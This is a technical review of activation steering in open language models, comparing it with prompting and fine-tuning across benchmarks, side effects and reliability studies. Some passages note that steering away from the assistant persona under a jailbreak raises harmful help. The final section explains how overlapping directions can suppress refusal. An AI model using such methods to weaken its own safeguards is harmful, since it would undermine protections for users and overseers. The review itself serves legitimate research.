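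According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding and steering a concept took under a minute on one A100 GPU and required fewer than 500 examples. The researchers couldn't test closed models such as Claude. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method activates concepts in ways that prompting can't. That may be true of some concepts, but prompting beat every other method on AxBench, a steering benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), followed by fine-tuning.

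A follow-up on the same 512 concepts shows how much depends on a detail that is easy to overlook. In Llama-3.1-8B, every chat prompt ends with the same few tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The original study took its activations at the closing marker. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, compared all four positions:

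| Where the activations came from | Fears steered | Moods steered | All 512 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen separately for each layer | 72.7% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

A failed attempt to steer is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Anyone who had tried only the closing marker would have concluded that most fears have no usable direction in this model. For the last row, Davarmanesh and colleagues used the fact that half of their prompts begin with an instruction, such as to play someone who is afraid of marriage. At each layer, they picked the token with the most attention to that instruction. They then replaced the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention, because an instruction about marriage affects some questions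 much more than others. This raised the success rate above 90%.

### Layer and strength

Someone who has a direction must still choose which layers to apply it to. The middle layers are the usual choice, but larger models vary more. Davarmanesh and colleagues scored each layer by how often the chosen token's attention to the instruction was unusually high. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were highest between layers 5 and 20. In the 70-billion-weight Llama, only some layers scored highly, mostly early ones, while in the larger Qwen models the late layers scored highly. Even so, steering worked best when applied to every layer of the small Llama and to about 70 of the 80 layers of the large one, although steering half as many layers in the large one worked about as well.

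The effect of a given steering strength, such as 8, depends on the typical length of an activation vector, which differs between models and layers. Lu and colleagues therefore express strength relative to the average length of the residual stream at the layer they steer. Researchers usually choose the strength by trying several values, generating answers with each, and having a person or another model grade them. This is slow, and the single value it produces will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

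Hsu and colleagues calculate the strength from the activation itself:

$$h' = h + (c \cdot h + b)\,v$$

They keep $v$ fixed at a direction found by a probe and train only the "sensing vector" $c$ and the number $b$ in each layer, using ten example answers per task. In the two-number example, $c = (-0.6, -0.8)$ and $b = 5$ would reproduce "set the component to 5", while $c = 0$ gives plain addition. The method beat a fixed strength in nearly every combination of 11 tasks and four models.

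A trained strength also allows a kind of edit that a fixed strength doesn't. In one test, the model had to fill in a structured record. Steering made the text in one field more positive and in another more negative, while leaving a third as an exact copy of the input. On several tasks, a trained strength could steer the model even with a random direction or a single neuron in each layer, though usually less well, so success on a task is poor evidence that $v$ represents the concept it is labeled with.

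Steering too strongly usually makes a model fixate on the concept and then become incoherent. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an exception in DeepSeek R1, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Steering some features too strongly made R1 go back to its original behaviour, and it became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire suspected that training on reasoning had made the model better at noticing its own confusion. But McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes's *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports self-correction under steering in Llama-3.3-70B, which had no such training, so reasoning training can't be the whole explanation. A sweep over strengths should continue past the first failure in both directions, since a lack of effect may mean that the steering was too strong.

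### Which tokens, and when

The program must also specify which tokens to edit. The early method with a single pair of prompts added its vector at the first token position. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* edits every token after the prompt but none in it, and the RFM study edits all tokens. ReFT edits only a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, but the effect still reaches the answer through the prompt's cached keys and values. Prompt-only editing adds a small, fixed amount of computation, regardless of the answer's length. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trains steering vectors specifically for prompt-only editing.

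The token at which an edit starts can determine whether it works. Goodfire normally steers from the first token of a model's response, but steering R1 from the first token of its reasoning failed. Steering worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". In one example, Goodfire asked "What is 1024 times 2?" and turned up a feature for division so that the model would reason about dividing instead.

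Goodfire hypothesizes that R1 treats this opening as a continuation of the prompt. More than 95% of R1's English reasoning traces start with "Okay,", so the opening carries almost no information about the answer. Goodfire also found *attention sinks*, tokens with unusually large activations, near the end of the opening, whereas in other models they appear at the very start of the response. Both observations fit the hypothesis, but Goodfire hadn't investigated the effect systematically.

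A hook can start the edit after the opening by counting generated tokens or by checking the output to detect when the opening is complete. Counting is simpler but less reliable, because the opening varies in length. The right starting point also depends on the model, so it is worth searching for separately, as with the layer and the strength.

In a system with several stages, the programmer also has to choose which stage to edit. Zhou's building-inspection system first describes the photographs and then reasons about the description. Steering only the first stage produced 94.4% of the full effect.

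### Steering on a condition

Steering that is always on affects every request, including those where nobody wants it, so conditional steering adds a test for when to apply the edit. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) uses a condition vector to recognise a kind of prompt and a behaviour vector to change how the model responds. The user chooses a layer, a similarity threshold and whether to steer above or below it, for example "refuse if the prompt's similarity to the condition vector exceeds the threshold". The program checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt, and if it is met, applies the behaviour vector in the passes that follow. Checking once takes little compute, but the program can't react to anything the model writes later in the answer.

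Other rules are graded. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens the edit when an activation already points the desired way, and also when the prompt looks unlike the examples that produced the direction. For the second part, it ranks the prompt's unfamiliarity against a reference set, as a fraction $r$ between 0 and 1. Up to a chosen rank $p$ the edit keeps its full strength, and above $p$ it shrinks in a straight line to nothing:

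$$g = \frac{1-r}{1-p} \qquad \text{for } r > p$$

With $p = 0.9$, a prompt more unusual than 95% of the reference set is steered at half the usual strength. This is a sensible default because nobody has tested the direction on such prompts. *GAPS* (2026) selects which individual neurons to steer at every generation step, whereas the other conditional methods apply the whole vector or a scaled version of it.

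How well a threshold works depends on the data used to set it. Activation capping sets its minimum at the 25th percentile of components along the assistant direction in a sample of English answers. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the average activation during ordinary answers in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Only the English average was above the threshold. In the other 30 languages, capping would therefore alter the model's normal state, which it is supposed to leave alone, with the largest changes in languages with little text on the web.

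The direction transfers across languages better than the threshold does, although it also changes. Yoo and colleagues found that the cosine similarity with the English direction was 0.911 for Spanish and 0.378 for Swahili, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They also steered the model under a jailbreak that tells it to play a harmful character. Across nine languages, steering towards the assistant lowered the rate of clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. When they steered away from the assistant, using each language's own direction raised the rate by only 2.1 percentage points more than using the English direction. For this purpose, recalibrating the threshold seems more urgent than finding a new direction for every language.

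### Golden Gate Claude and Ember

The public first encountered steering on 23 May 2024, when Anthropic put a modified Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) explains that the company had found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and increased its activation. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The demonstration was good evidence that the feature influences what the model talks about. Because the edit applied to every prompt, the model also brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

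In December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, which let customers program with such features in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B until the company withdrew the interface. Its *Quickstart* lists three ways to find a feature. Customers could search the labels by meaning, or supply two sets of conversations and get the features that best distinguished them. The third way, Auto Steer, took a written request such as "be funny" and chose both the features and their strengths. It was the easiest to use, but customers had to find out for themselves what it had changed.

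Customers could also write rules. The guide's example makes a model tell jokes when it talks like a pirate, and stops the answer if there is too much pirate in it:

```python
variant.set_when(pirates, {joke_features[0]: 0.5, joke_features[1]: 0.5})
variant.abort_when(pirate_features > 0.75)
```

Here `pirates` is a condition that another function, AutoConditional, built from the word "pirates" by choosing five features and a threshold. The first line changes features, while the second only reads them and controls whether the model continues. According to the guide, the resulting pirate jokes may not be very good, so a rule can fire correctly and still not produce what its author wanted.

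In a more serious application, Goodfire turned up a refusal feature whenever the activations matched the pattern of a jailbreak. It claimed that this made the model much harder to jailbreak with no loss of performance or speed. As with any monitor, how well such a rule works depends as much on its false alarms as on the strength of the refusal.

An Ember edit was a small piece of data, separate from the model. Customers could save it as a JSON file, and the program sent it with each request, so many customers with different edits could in principle share one copy of the weights. People who run open models themselves can get similar convenience from toolkits such as *AI Steerability 360*, which Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues presented in July 2026.

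## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Goodfire argued in a November 2024 essay that steering gives developers finer control than prompting. Prompts tend to be all or nothing, because a developer either asks the model to be concise or doesn't. A feature has an adjustable strength, so the developer can increase conciseness a little or a lot, and can even give each user a slider. Goodfire added that picking a feature requires no data or training run. It implied but did not state that the edit takes up no room in the prompt and is quick to undo.

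Goodfire recommended using steering in addition to a careful prompt, but thought it would often make fine-tuning unnecessary. Its only measurements were in a chart of response length for a model steered to be concise, with no prompted or fine-tuned model for comparison. Other researchers have since made such comparisons, but only on open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

### The same task for every method

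In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma-2 models answer ordinary requests while bringing in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They tested two layers in each of two models and took 500 concepts per layer from a sparse autoencoder's feature labels. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers expressing each concept, at a cost of less than half a cent per concept. Gemma wrote 72 ordinary answers for contrast.

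For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it in front of the request. For steering, they tried 14 strengths per concept, picked the best one on five requests and scored it on five others. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept ($c$), relevance to the request ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The combined score is the harmonic mean,

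$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. These are the averages for each model:

| Method | What it changes | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input text | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Activations, along several trained directions | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | Added weight matrices | 0.64 | 0.59 |
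| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | Activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activations | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Probe direction | Activations | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The full fine-tuning result covers only 20 concepts because full fine-tuning is expensive. Prompting did much better on the larger model while LoRA did slightly worse, so extrapolating from either model to one a hundred times larger would be risky.

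Whether fine-tuning outperformed steering depends on whether LoReFT counts as steering. Wu and colleagues classify it as fine-tuning because it learns from example answers through gradient-based training. But it edits activations and leaves the weights unchanged, and it beat LoRA in all four layers tested. With the same data, a trained change to activations can therefore work better than a trained change to weights.

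Goodfire's "no data" argument is weak in this comparison. The feature edit needs no examples from the customer, but it scored about a quarter as much as LoRA, which needed half a cent's worth of examples. Examples of expert behaviour would cost more. Probes were among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because the feature labels were poor, a problem Wu and colleagues had also acknowledged. They relabelled features of Gemma-2-9B by finding which ones were active on forum posts with a given tag, such as "baseball". They kept the best matches and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several forums, steering then scored close to LoRA but still below prompting.

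The comparison somewhat favors the features because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts, while the new labels are simpler. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, and LoRA might have too. Still, better labels closed most of the gap with prompting on the concept score, so poor labels probably explain much of the original result. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless call steering "controlled" damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

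### How the scoring formula can change the ranking

Suppose a prompt leads to perfect answers half the time and to good answers that omit the concept the other half. The scores for concept, relevance and fluency alternate between (2, 2, 2) and (0, 2, 2). A steering vector gives (1, 1, 2) every time, with the concept always present but weak and the answer only partly relevant. Averaged over the answers, three common formulas give:

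| Formula | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Product | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Steering ranks first under the harmonic mean, while the prompt ranks first under the plain average and the product. Under the plain average, a fluent answer gets credit even if the concept is missing. That answer gets zero under the harmonic mean and the product, but the product scores a perfect answer far higher than a mediocre one. A company that needs the concept in every answer might reasonably prefer the steering vector, and one that can discard bad answers would prefer the prompt.

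The harmonic mean also magnifies the judge's mistakes, since one wrong zero reduces the answer's overall score to zero. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers on or close to the topic that the judge had given a concept score of 0. In a small trial, students were more generous than the judge on some scores, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another.

### Broad aims and exact wording

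*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., March 2026) tested control at three levels of detail. The first level sets a broad aim, such as making the model more repetitive. The second specifies the manner, such as restating a point immediately in other words. The third requires exact wording, in this example the characters "(i.e.,". The test has 72 targets covering language, personality and sentiment, and a judge scores answers from 0 to 4 on the same three qualities as in AxBench.

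Averaging the harmonic means over the three subject areas gives these results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The averages in the study's text are somewhat lower for the two steering methods, but the pattern is the same. RePS trains a vector on pairs of answers, one that shows the target behaviour and one that doesn't. It matched the prompt on broad aims in all three models tested, but on exact wording it scored only about 1.0 in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

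Xu and colleagues found that the concept score for exact wording often stayed low even when steering was strong enough to spoil the answer, probably because the model has to write several particular tokens in order, once, at a suitable place. A vector added equally at every token can make a tone more likely throughout, but it doesn't specify which token comes next.

Results from October 2026 point the same way. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested five simple constraints on three models, including lowercase text, no commas and a fixed last sentence. The prompts stated the constraint outright. The steering methods had to convey it through a direction that came from 1,014 pairs of prompts with and without the instruction. Prompting succeeded in 90 to 96% of cases, and the best steering method for each model in 28 to 39%. When the answer had to end with "Hope this helps!",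 every steering method failed every time. (A developer who really wants that ending can add it with one line of ordinary code.)

Cai and colleagues tested mostly simple methods, such as differences of means and probe directions, so their figures don't apply to trained edits like LoReFT. Neither study included a fine-tuned model, so these results can't confirm that fine-tuning is good at exact wording, though it may well be.

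### Imitating what a prompt does

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took the success of prompting as a starting point and measured what a prompt does to the activations:

1. Add an instruction to a question, for example to be sycophantic, and have the model answer.
2. Run the same answer through the model again, this time after the question alone.
3. At each token, subtract the second activation from the first.

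To reproduce the prompt's effect, a steering method would have to add exactly this difference. Its size varies a lot from token to token. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was largest at punctuation between sentences and at points where the answer could become more or less sycophantic, and very small at many other tokens.

A constant steering vector can't reproduce a prompt's effect when that effect varies from token to token. Suppose the prompt shifts three successive activations by 6, 0 and 0 along some direction. The constant shift with the smallest squared error is 2, which gives an error of 16 + 4 + 4 = 24, compared with 36 for no shift. It moves the first activation too little and also moves the other two, which should stay unchanged. The prompt may also shift activations in different directions at different tokens, which no single vector can match at any strength.

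Heyman and Vandeputte therefore calculate the strength from each token's own activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,v$$

The user can set the overall strength $\alpha$. Training adjusts $v$, $w$ and $b$ in every layer to match the activations under the prompt as closely as possible. The formula resembles the trained strength of Hsu and colleagues, but the training target differs.

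They tested the method on two AxBench subsets, layer 20 of each Gemma model:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA, as in AxBench | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| LoRA with RePS training | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| LoReFT with RePS training | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| Constant vectors in every layer, trained to match the prompt | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Token-dependent strength in every layer, trained to match the prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 |

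The new method beats the prompt and both versions of LoRA. On the smaller model, it raised the concept score from 0.719 under the prompt to 1.064 but lowered relevance from 1.760 to 1.427. Relevance fell less on the larger model, from 1.858 to 1.743.

The new method's lead over prompting also depends on combining the three scores with a harmonic mean. With a plain average, the prompt scores slightly higher, at 1.184 to 1.178 on the smaller model and 1.348 to 1.347 on the larger one. The plain average is fairer to a prompt that produces relevant answers without the concept. The trained methods also had example answers written by a stronger model, an advantage the prompted Gemma models lacked.

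Varying the steering strength from token to token explains only part of the improvement. Constant vectors in every layer came fairly close to the version with varying strength when trained on the same target. On Gemma-2-9B, a constant vector in a single layer scored 0.903, compared with 0.900 for the version with varying strength. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers partly redistribute the effect of a constant vector to the right tokens.

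Prompting alone worked better than activation methods for instructions about format and language in Gemma-2-9B, the largest model tested. It succeeded in 85.7% of cases, compared with 71.9% for the best activation method. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as "use three sections", and one direction for "sections" can't represent every possible number.

Combining the two worked best. The researchers added a version of their method that edits a single layer to the ordinary prompt, and it raised the success rate in all four models:

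| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt and steering | Change in coherence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 89.8% | −2.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8% | 83.2% | −4.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 85.5% | −6.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7% | 93.1% | −0.2 |

This is good support for Goodfire's advice to steer in addition to prompting. The method is harder to justify as a replacement for the prompt, because it first requires a prompt that works, and the trained edit must then save at least as much in later use as its training required.

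### Agents and reasoning

One part of RealControlBench tests tool use over more than one response. The model receives a request and a list of tools, and should call a tool, ask for missing information, or decline because no tool fits. The program then supplies whatever was missing and checks whether the model makes the correct tool call.

In Qwen3-8B, one steering method chose the right first step slightly more often than prompting did (42.0% of cases compared with 40.5%), but it got both the first step and the later call right less often (16.3% compared with 24.5%). A test of the first step alone would have wrongly ranked the steering method higher. Prompting did better on the full sequence in all three models, with the largest gap in Gemma-2-9B (45.3% compared with 26.5%).

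In longer conversations with working tools, the best steering method slightly outperformed the prompt in every model. Out of 600 conversations, Qwen succeeded in 63 with steering and 57 with the prompt, and Gemma in 7 and 6. The gap was larger for Llama, at 42 and 28. Luck could explain much of the difference, because the best of five or six steering methods was chosen after the results were in. All of these success rates, at about 10% or less, are too low for deployment.

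Steering did better than prompting on mathematics. A direction derived from some problems in a set raised Qwen's accuracy on other problems in that set from 81.4% to 84.3%, while prompting lowered it to 79.3%. The gain didn't reliably carry over to other problem sets. None of the steering methods improved Qwen's results on the 2023 AMC, an American school competition.

Cai and colleagues also tried to shorten the models' reasoning, which is close to Goodfire's own example of conciseness. Prompting shortened Qwen's reasoning by 41.5% and lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 77.0%, while the most effective steering method shortened it by 3.2%. In Llama, one steering method shortened reasoning by 22.8% but lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%. Prompting shortened it by 29.6% and left accuracy at 47.2%.

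### Strength, room and reversal

Steering strength can be adjusted continuously, as Goodfire claimed, but changing it affects more than the target concept. In AxBench, increasing the strength lowered relevance for every steering method, and in the earlier layers the concept score rose and then fell. Xu and colleagues likewise found that the combined score generally peaked at a moderate strength. The useful range is therefore limited, even before considering other lost abilities and variation between inputs. None of these studies compared adjusting the strength with prompts that ask for degrees, such as "answer in about 50 words", so the claim that prompts can't provide degrees remains untested.

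The claim about training holds only for ready-made features and simple averages. Every activation edit that rivalled prompting or LoRA across AxBench's concepts needed training on examples or, in Jørgensen and Hansen's case, a large set of tagged posts.

Steering saves room in the prompt, but often only a little. A 200-token instruction takes up 0.2% of a 100,000-token context, and a server can cache it between requests. Steering would save much more if it replaced a prompt containing dozens of worked examples. None of the studies measured how much time or money it saves. Cai and colleagues state that steering has little computational overhead, but they didn't time it.

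Developers can turn off steering quickly, but they can also quickly delete a prompt or detach a LoRA file. Steering is clearly easier to reverse only when the alternative is a permanent change to the weights, whether from fine-tuning or a weight edit, and nobody kept the old values. Whichever method the developer switches off, earlier answers remain in the conversation and can influence later ones.

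In the table below, an asterisk marks entries with weak evidence. These entries follow from how the method works or from a developer's claim, and these comparisons include no measurement of them.

| | Prompting | LoRA | Ready-made feature or difference of means | Trained activation edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | None, or a few examples | 72 answers per concept in AxBench | None for a labelled feature, 144 answers for a difference of means in AxBench | 72 answers per concept in AxBench for LoReFT |
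| Set-up cost | Writing and testing the text* | A training run | A search for the strength, after someone has trained and labelled the autoencoder or collected the answers | A training run, often with a search for the strength |
| Running cost | Extra tokens in each request* | None once merged into the weights* | One vector addition per edited token and layer* | A small calculation per edited token and layer* |
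| Fineness of control | From broad aims to exact wording | Single concepts; exact wording untested* | Broad aims and manner, almost never exact wording | Broad aims and manner, exact wording sometimes |
| Persistence | While the text is in the context | While attached, or permanently if merged | While the software applies it | While the software applies it |
| Reversibility | Delete the text* | Detach or subtract the matrices* | Switch it off* | Switch it off* |

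## Where steering fails, and what else it changes

The scores in these comparisons are averages over many requests, and most measure only the target behaviour, relevance and fluency. Anyone who deploys a steered model also needs to know how often the edit fails on individual requests and how it affects abilities it wasn't meant to change.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026). They compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 15 metrics and up to 500 concepts. One metric scores the target concept. Eleven measure side effects on relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. The other three measure transfer to other languages and how much results depend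 on the number and choice of training examples.

They combine the eleven side effects into one number:

$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j^{\text{unsteered}} - x_j^{\text{steered}}}{r_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the score on metric $j$ and $r_j$ is its range. For metrics where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed. On both models, every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did also had a larger $D$ than the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which varies the steering strength from token to token in every layer, raised the concept score by 1.20 points out of 2 on one model and 1.30 on the other. Its $D$ was 0.11 and 0.12, so the eleven scores got worse by an average of 11% or 12% of their range.

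The result hardly depends on weighting the metrics equally. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights for each model, and in more than 99.8% of them no steering method beat the prompt on both counts. When they concentrated the weights on a few metrics, the share fell to about 90%. But some steering methods express a concept more strongly than the prompt, which may justify the losses elsewhere. $D$ also lets gains cancel losses, so an improvement in mathematics could hide an increase in help with harmful requests.

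The same side-effect tests covered prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, although full fine-tuning was tested on at most 20 concepts. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-9B, on scales from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
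| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Token-dependent strength in every layer | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

Fine-tuning also makes answers go off topic, and the best steering method does about as well as LoRA in English and better in other languages. Other comparisons are narrower. AxBench included fine-tuning but measured side effects only on relevance and fluency. The study of Goodfire's Auto Steer discussed below included prompting but no fine-tuned model.

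### The effect varies and can reverse

According to *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), Tan and colleagues found in *Analysing the generalisation and reliability of steering vectors* (2024) that some concepts are "anti-steerable", meaning that the steering vector produces the opposite of the intended behaviour. They also found that accidental biases account for much of how well steering works on individual inputs.

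Suppose, for example, that a developer derives a vector for caution from multiple-choice questions in which the cautious answer is usually A. The resulting vector raises the logit of the cautious answer by 1 and the logit of "A" by 2. If the cautious answer to a new question is A, its lead over B grows by 3. If the cautious answer is B, its lead changes by 1 − 2 = −1, so the vector makes the model less cautious. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the average effect is +1. A developer who checked only the average would conclude that the vector works, even though it makes the model less cautious on half the questions. Making A the cautious answer in only half the examples used to derive the vector would cancel out the preference for A.

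Some variation remains even with balanced examples. A push of 2 logits changes the answer if the desired one is 1 logit behind, but not if it is 6 behind.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) gave Llama models instructions such as "be funny" through prompts and through Auto Steer. For all methods, the behaviour scores clustered at 1 (no effect) and 5 (complete effect), so an average of about 3.3 mostly mixes successes with failures. Even a vector that works well can occasionally have the opposite effect. Zhou's fear direction changed the ratings of 40 of the 65 earthquake-damaged buildings in his test set, making 38 more severe and 2 less severe.

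Steering results also depend on the choice of training examples. Yang and colleagues built each concept's vector five times, each time from a different sample of 24 examples. For differences of means on Gemma-2-2B, the combined score rose by an average of 0.027, with a standard deviation between samples of 0.039, so a different 24 examples could turn the gain into a loss. LoRA gained 0.392 with a standard deviation of 0.100, so a different sample is much less likely to erase its gain. Building a vector several times from different examples is an easy way to find out whether more data is necessary.

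### Too much strength breaks the text

A weak edit usually has no visible effect because the rest of the residual stream outweighs it. A very strong edit dominates the residual stream, so the model generates a word related to the steered concept. That word then becomes part of the context and makes another related word even more likely.

*Mind the Coherence Gap*, a week-long project from January 2025 on Goodfire's API, gives an example of the second case. When Auto Steer was used to make Llama more creative, the model's answer to a request for a story about a magical forest began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark". Across 10 steering goals with 30 prompts each, Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Auto Steer sets its own strengths, so the experiment doesn't show how coherence changes as strength increases from a harmless level to this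 one.

Zhou measured such a curve on a different task, sorting photographs into four emotions. Steering at strength 1 adds the average difference between the model's activations for fearful and neutral photographs. A quarter of the photographs were fearful, but the unsteered model labelled only 5.4% of them that way. Strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 raised this to 12.9%, 17.9% and 60.4%. Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the four emotions, was 61.1% without steering, 33.9% at strength 1 and 36.8% at strength 2. Guessing would give 25%. At strength 1, the model still labelled too few photographs as fearful, but it had already lost most of its ability to tell the emotions apart.

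To avoid such strengths, Zhou rejected any that lowered balanced accuracy below 85% of its original value or put more than 80% of the photographs in the target class. A strength of 0.5 passed for fear, but none passed for sadness, because even the weakest positive strength made the model label nearly every photograph sad. A strength that passes can still have a different effect on new photographs. At 0.5, the fear direction raised the share labelled fearful by 7.5 percentage points on the photographs used to choose the strength, but by 45.7 points on new ones.

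*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (May 2026) offers two remedies for steering that is too strong. The first is to train the strength $\alpha$ together with the direction $v$, which avoids generating hundreds of answers to choose $\alpha$ for each new vector. The faster one of them learns, the more slowly the other must learn if training is to stay stable and still update both. For a model with $n$ numbers per token, the method therefore starts $\alpha$ at a size proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ and the entries of $v$ at about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and scales their learning rates in the same way. With $n = 4096$, these sizes are about 64 and 1/64, so the entries of $\alpha v$ start at a size of about 1.

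The second remedy is to edit only a few tokens of the prompt. This edit acts once, before the answer begins, whereas an edit to every token keeps steering the model toward the concept as it writes, even after the concept has appeared. With the new training method, prompt-only vectors did better on AxBench than vectors applied to every token. They also gave a better trade-off between preserving general ability and resisting attempts to suppress the concept. On Qwen2.5-32B, the effect could last through contexts of about 1,000 tokens, but many real conversations are far longer.

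Editing only the prompt can still cause side effects. LoReFT also edits only prompt tokens, and in the table above it loses about twice as much relevance in English as the token-dependent method, which edits every token in every layer. The two methods also differ in how they learn their edits, which probably explains part of the gap.

### General ability falls

Steering can also make a model worse at answering questions. Sprejer and colleagues tested this with 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and 14 target behaviours. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering. A language model scored behaviour and coherence, with 5 the best score for each:

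| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, unsteered | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

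The losses are large, but the comparison is biased towards prompting. The prompt barely changed the larger model's behaviour score, which makes side effects easy to avoid. Several of the behaviours, such as being professional, were already close to the maximum without steering. A fairer test would compare accuracy at equal behaviour scores.

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. Steering Llama 8B to be concise left accuracy at 60.8%, within sampling error of the unsteered model for 171 questions. Steering it to be educational lowered accuracy to 24.7%, no better than guessing among four options. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer without the required tag as wrong, so the drop includes some answers in which the model never clearly chose an option. A missing answer still fails the user, but fixing it is a different problem from restoring lost knowledge.

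Coherence and accuracy fell together, but their correlation was only about 0.3. This is too weak for a coherence score to replace an accuracy test, because a steered model can write fluent wrong answers.

How a test collects answers also affects how much damage it detects. Yang and colleagues also used MMLU, but they compared the logits of the answer options instead of having the model write out its reasoning. A model that goes off course halfway through a long argument might do well on their test, though it would do badly on one that required written reasoning. Their mathematics test does require written solutions, but it uses only the easiest problems.

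The best remedy so far is to train the edit. Yang and colleagues found that methods that learn from examples generally had fewer side effects, for a given effect on the concept, than methods that average activations or use a ready-made feature. They suggest that gradient training gives the edit feedback on the task, whereas a difference of means or a ready-made feature does not directly limit how behaviour changes. The choice of features also matters. In *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a language model that picked three features from a list of ten did better than Auto Steer on Llama 70B, in both behaviour and coherence. Some of the damage therefore comes from how Auto Steer chooses its edits, and other feature edits might do less harm.

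### Other behaviours move too

One cause of steering's side effects is overlap between directions. Suppose the directions for confidence and refusal have a cosine similarity of −0.3. Adding 8 units of confidence then removes 2.4 units of refusal, and the model may start to comply with requests it would otherwise decline. Directions at right angles can also affect each other, because later layers combine them.

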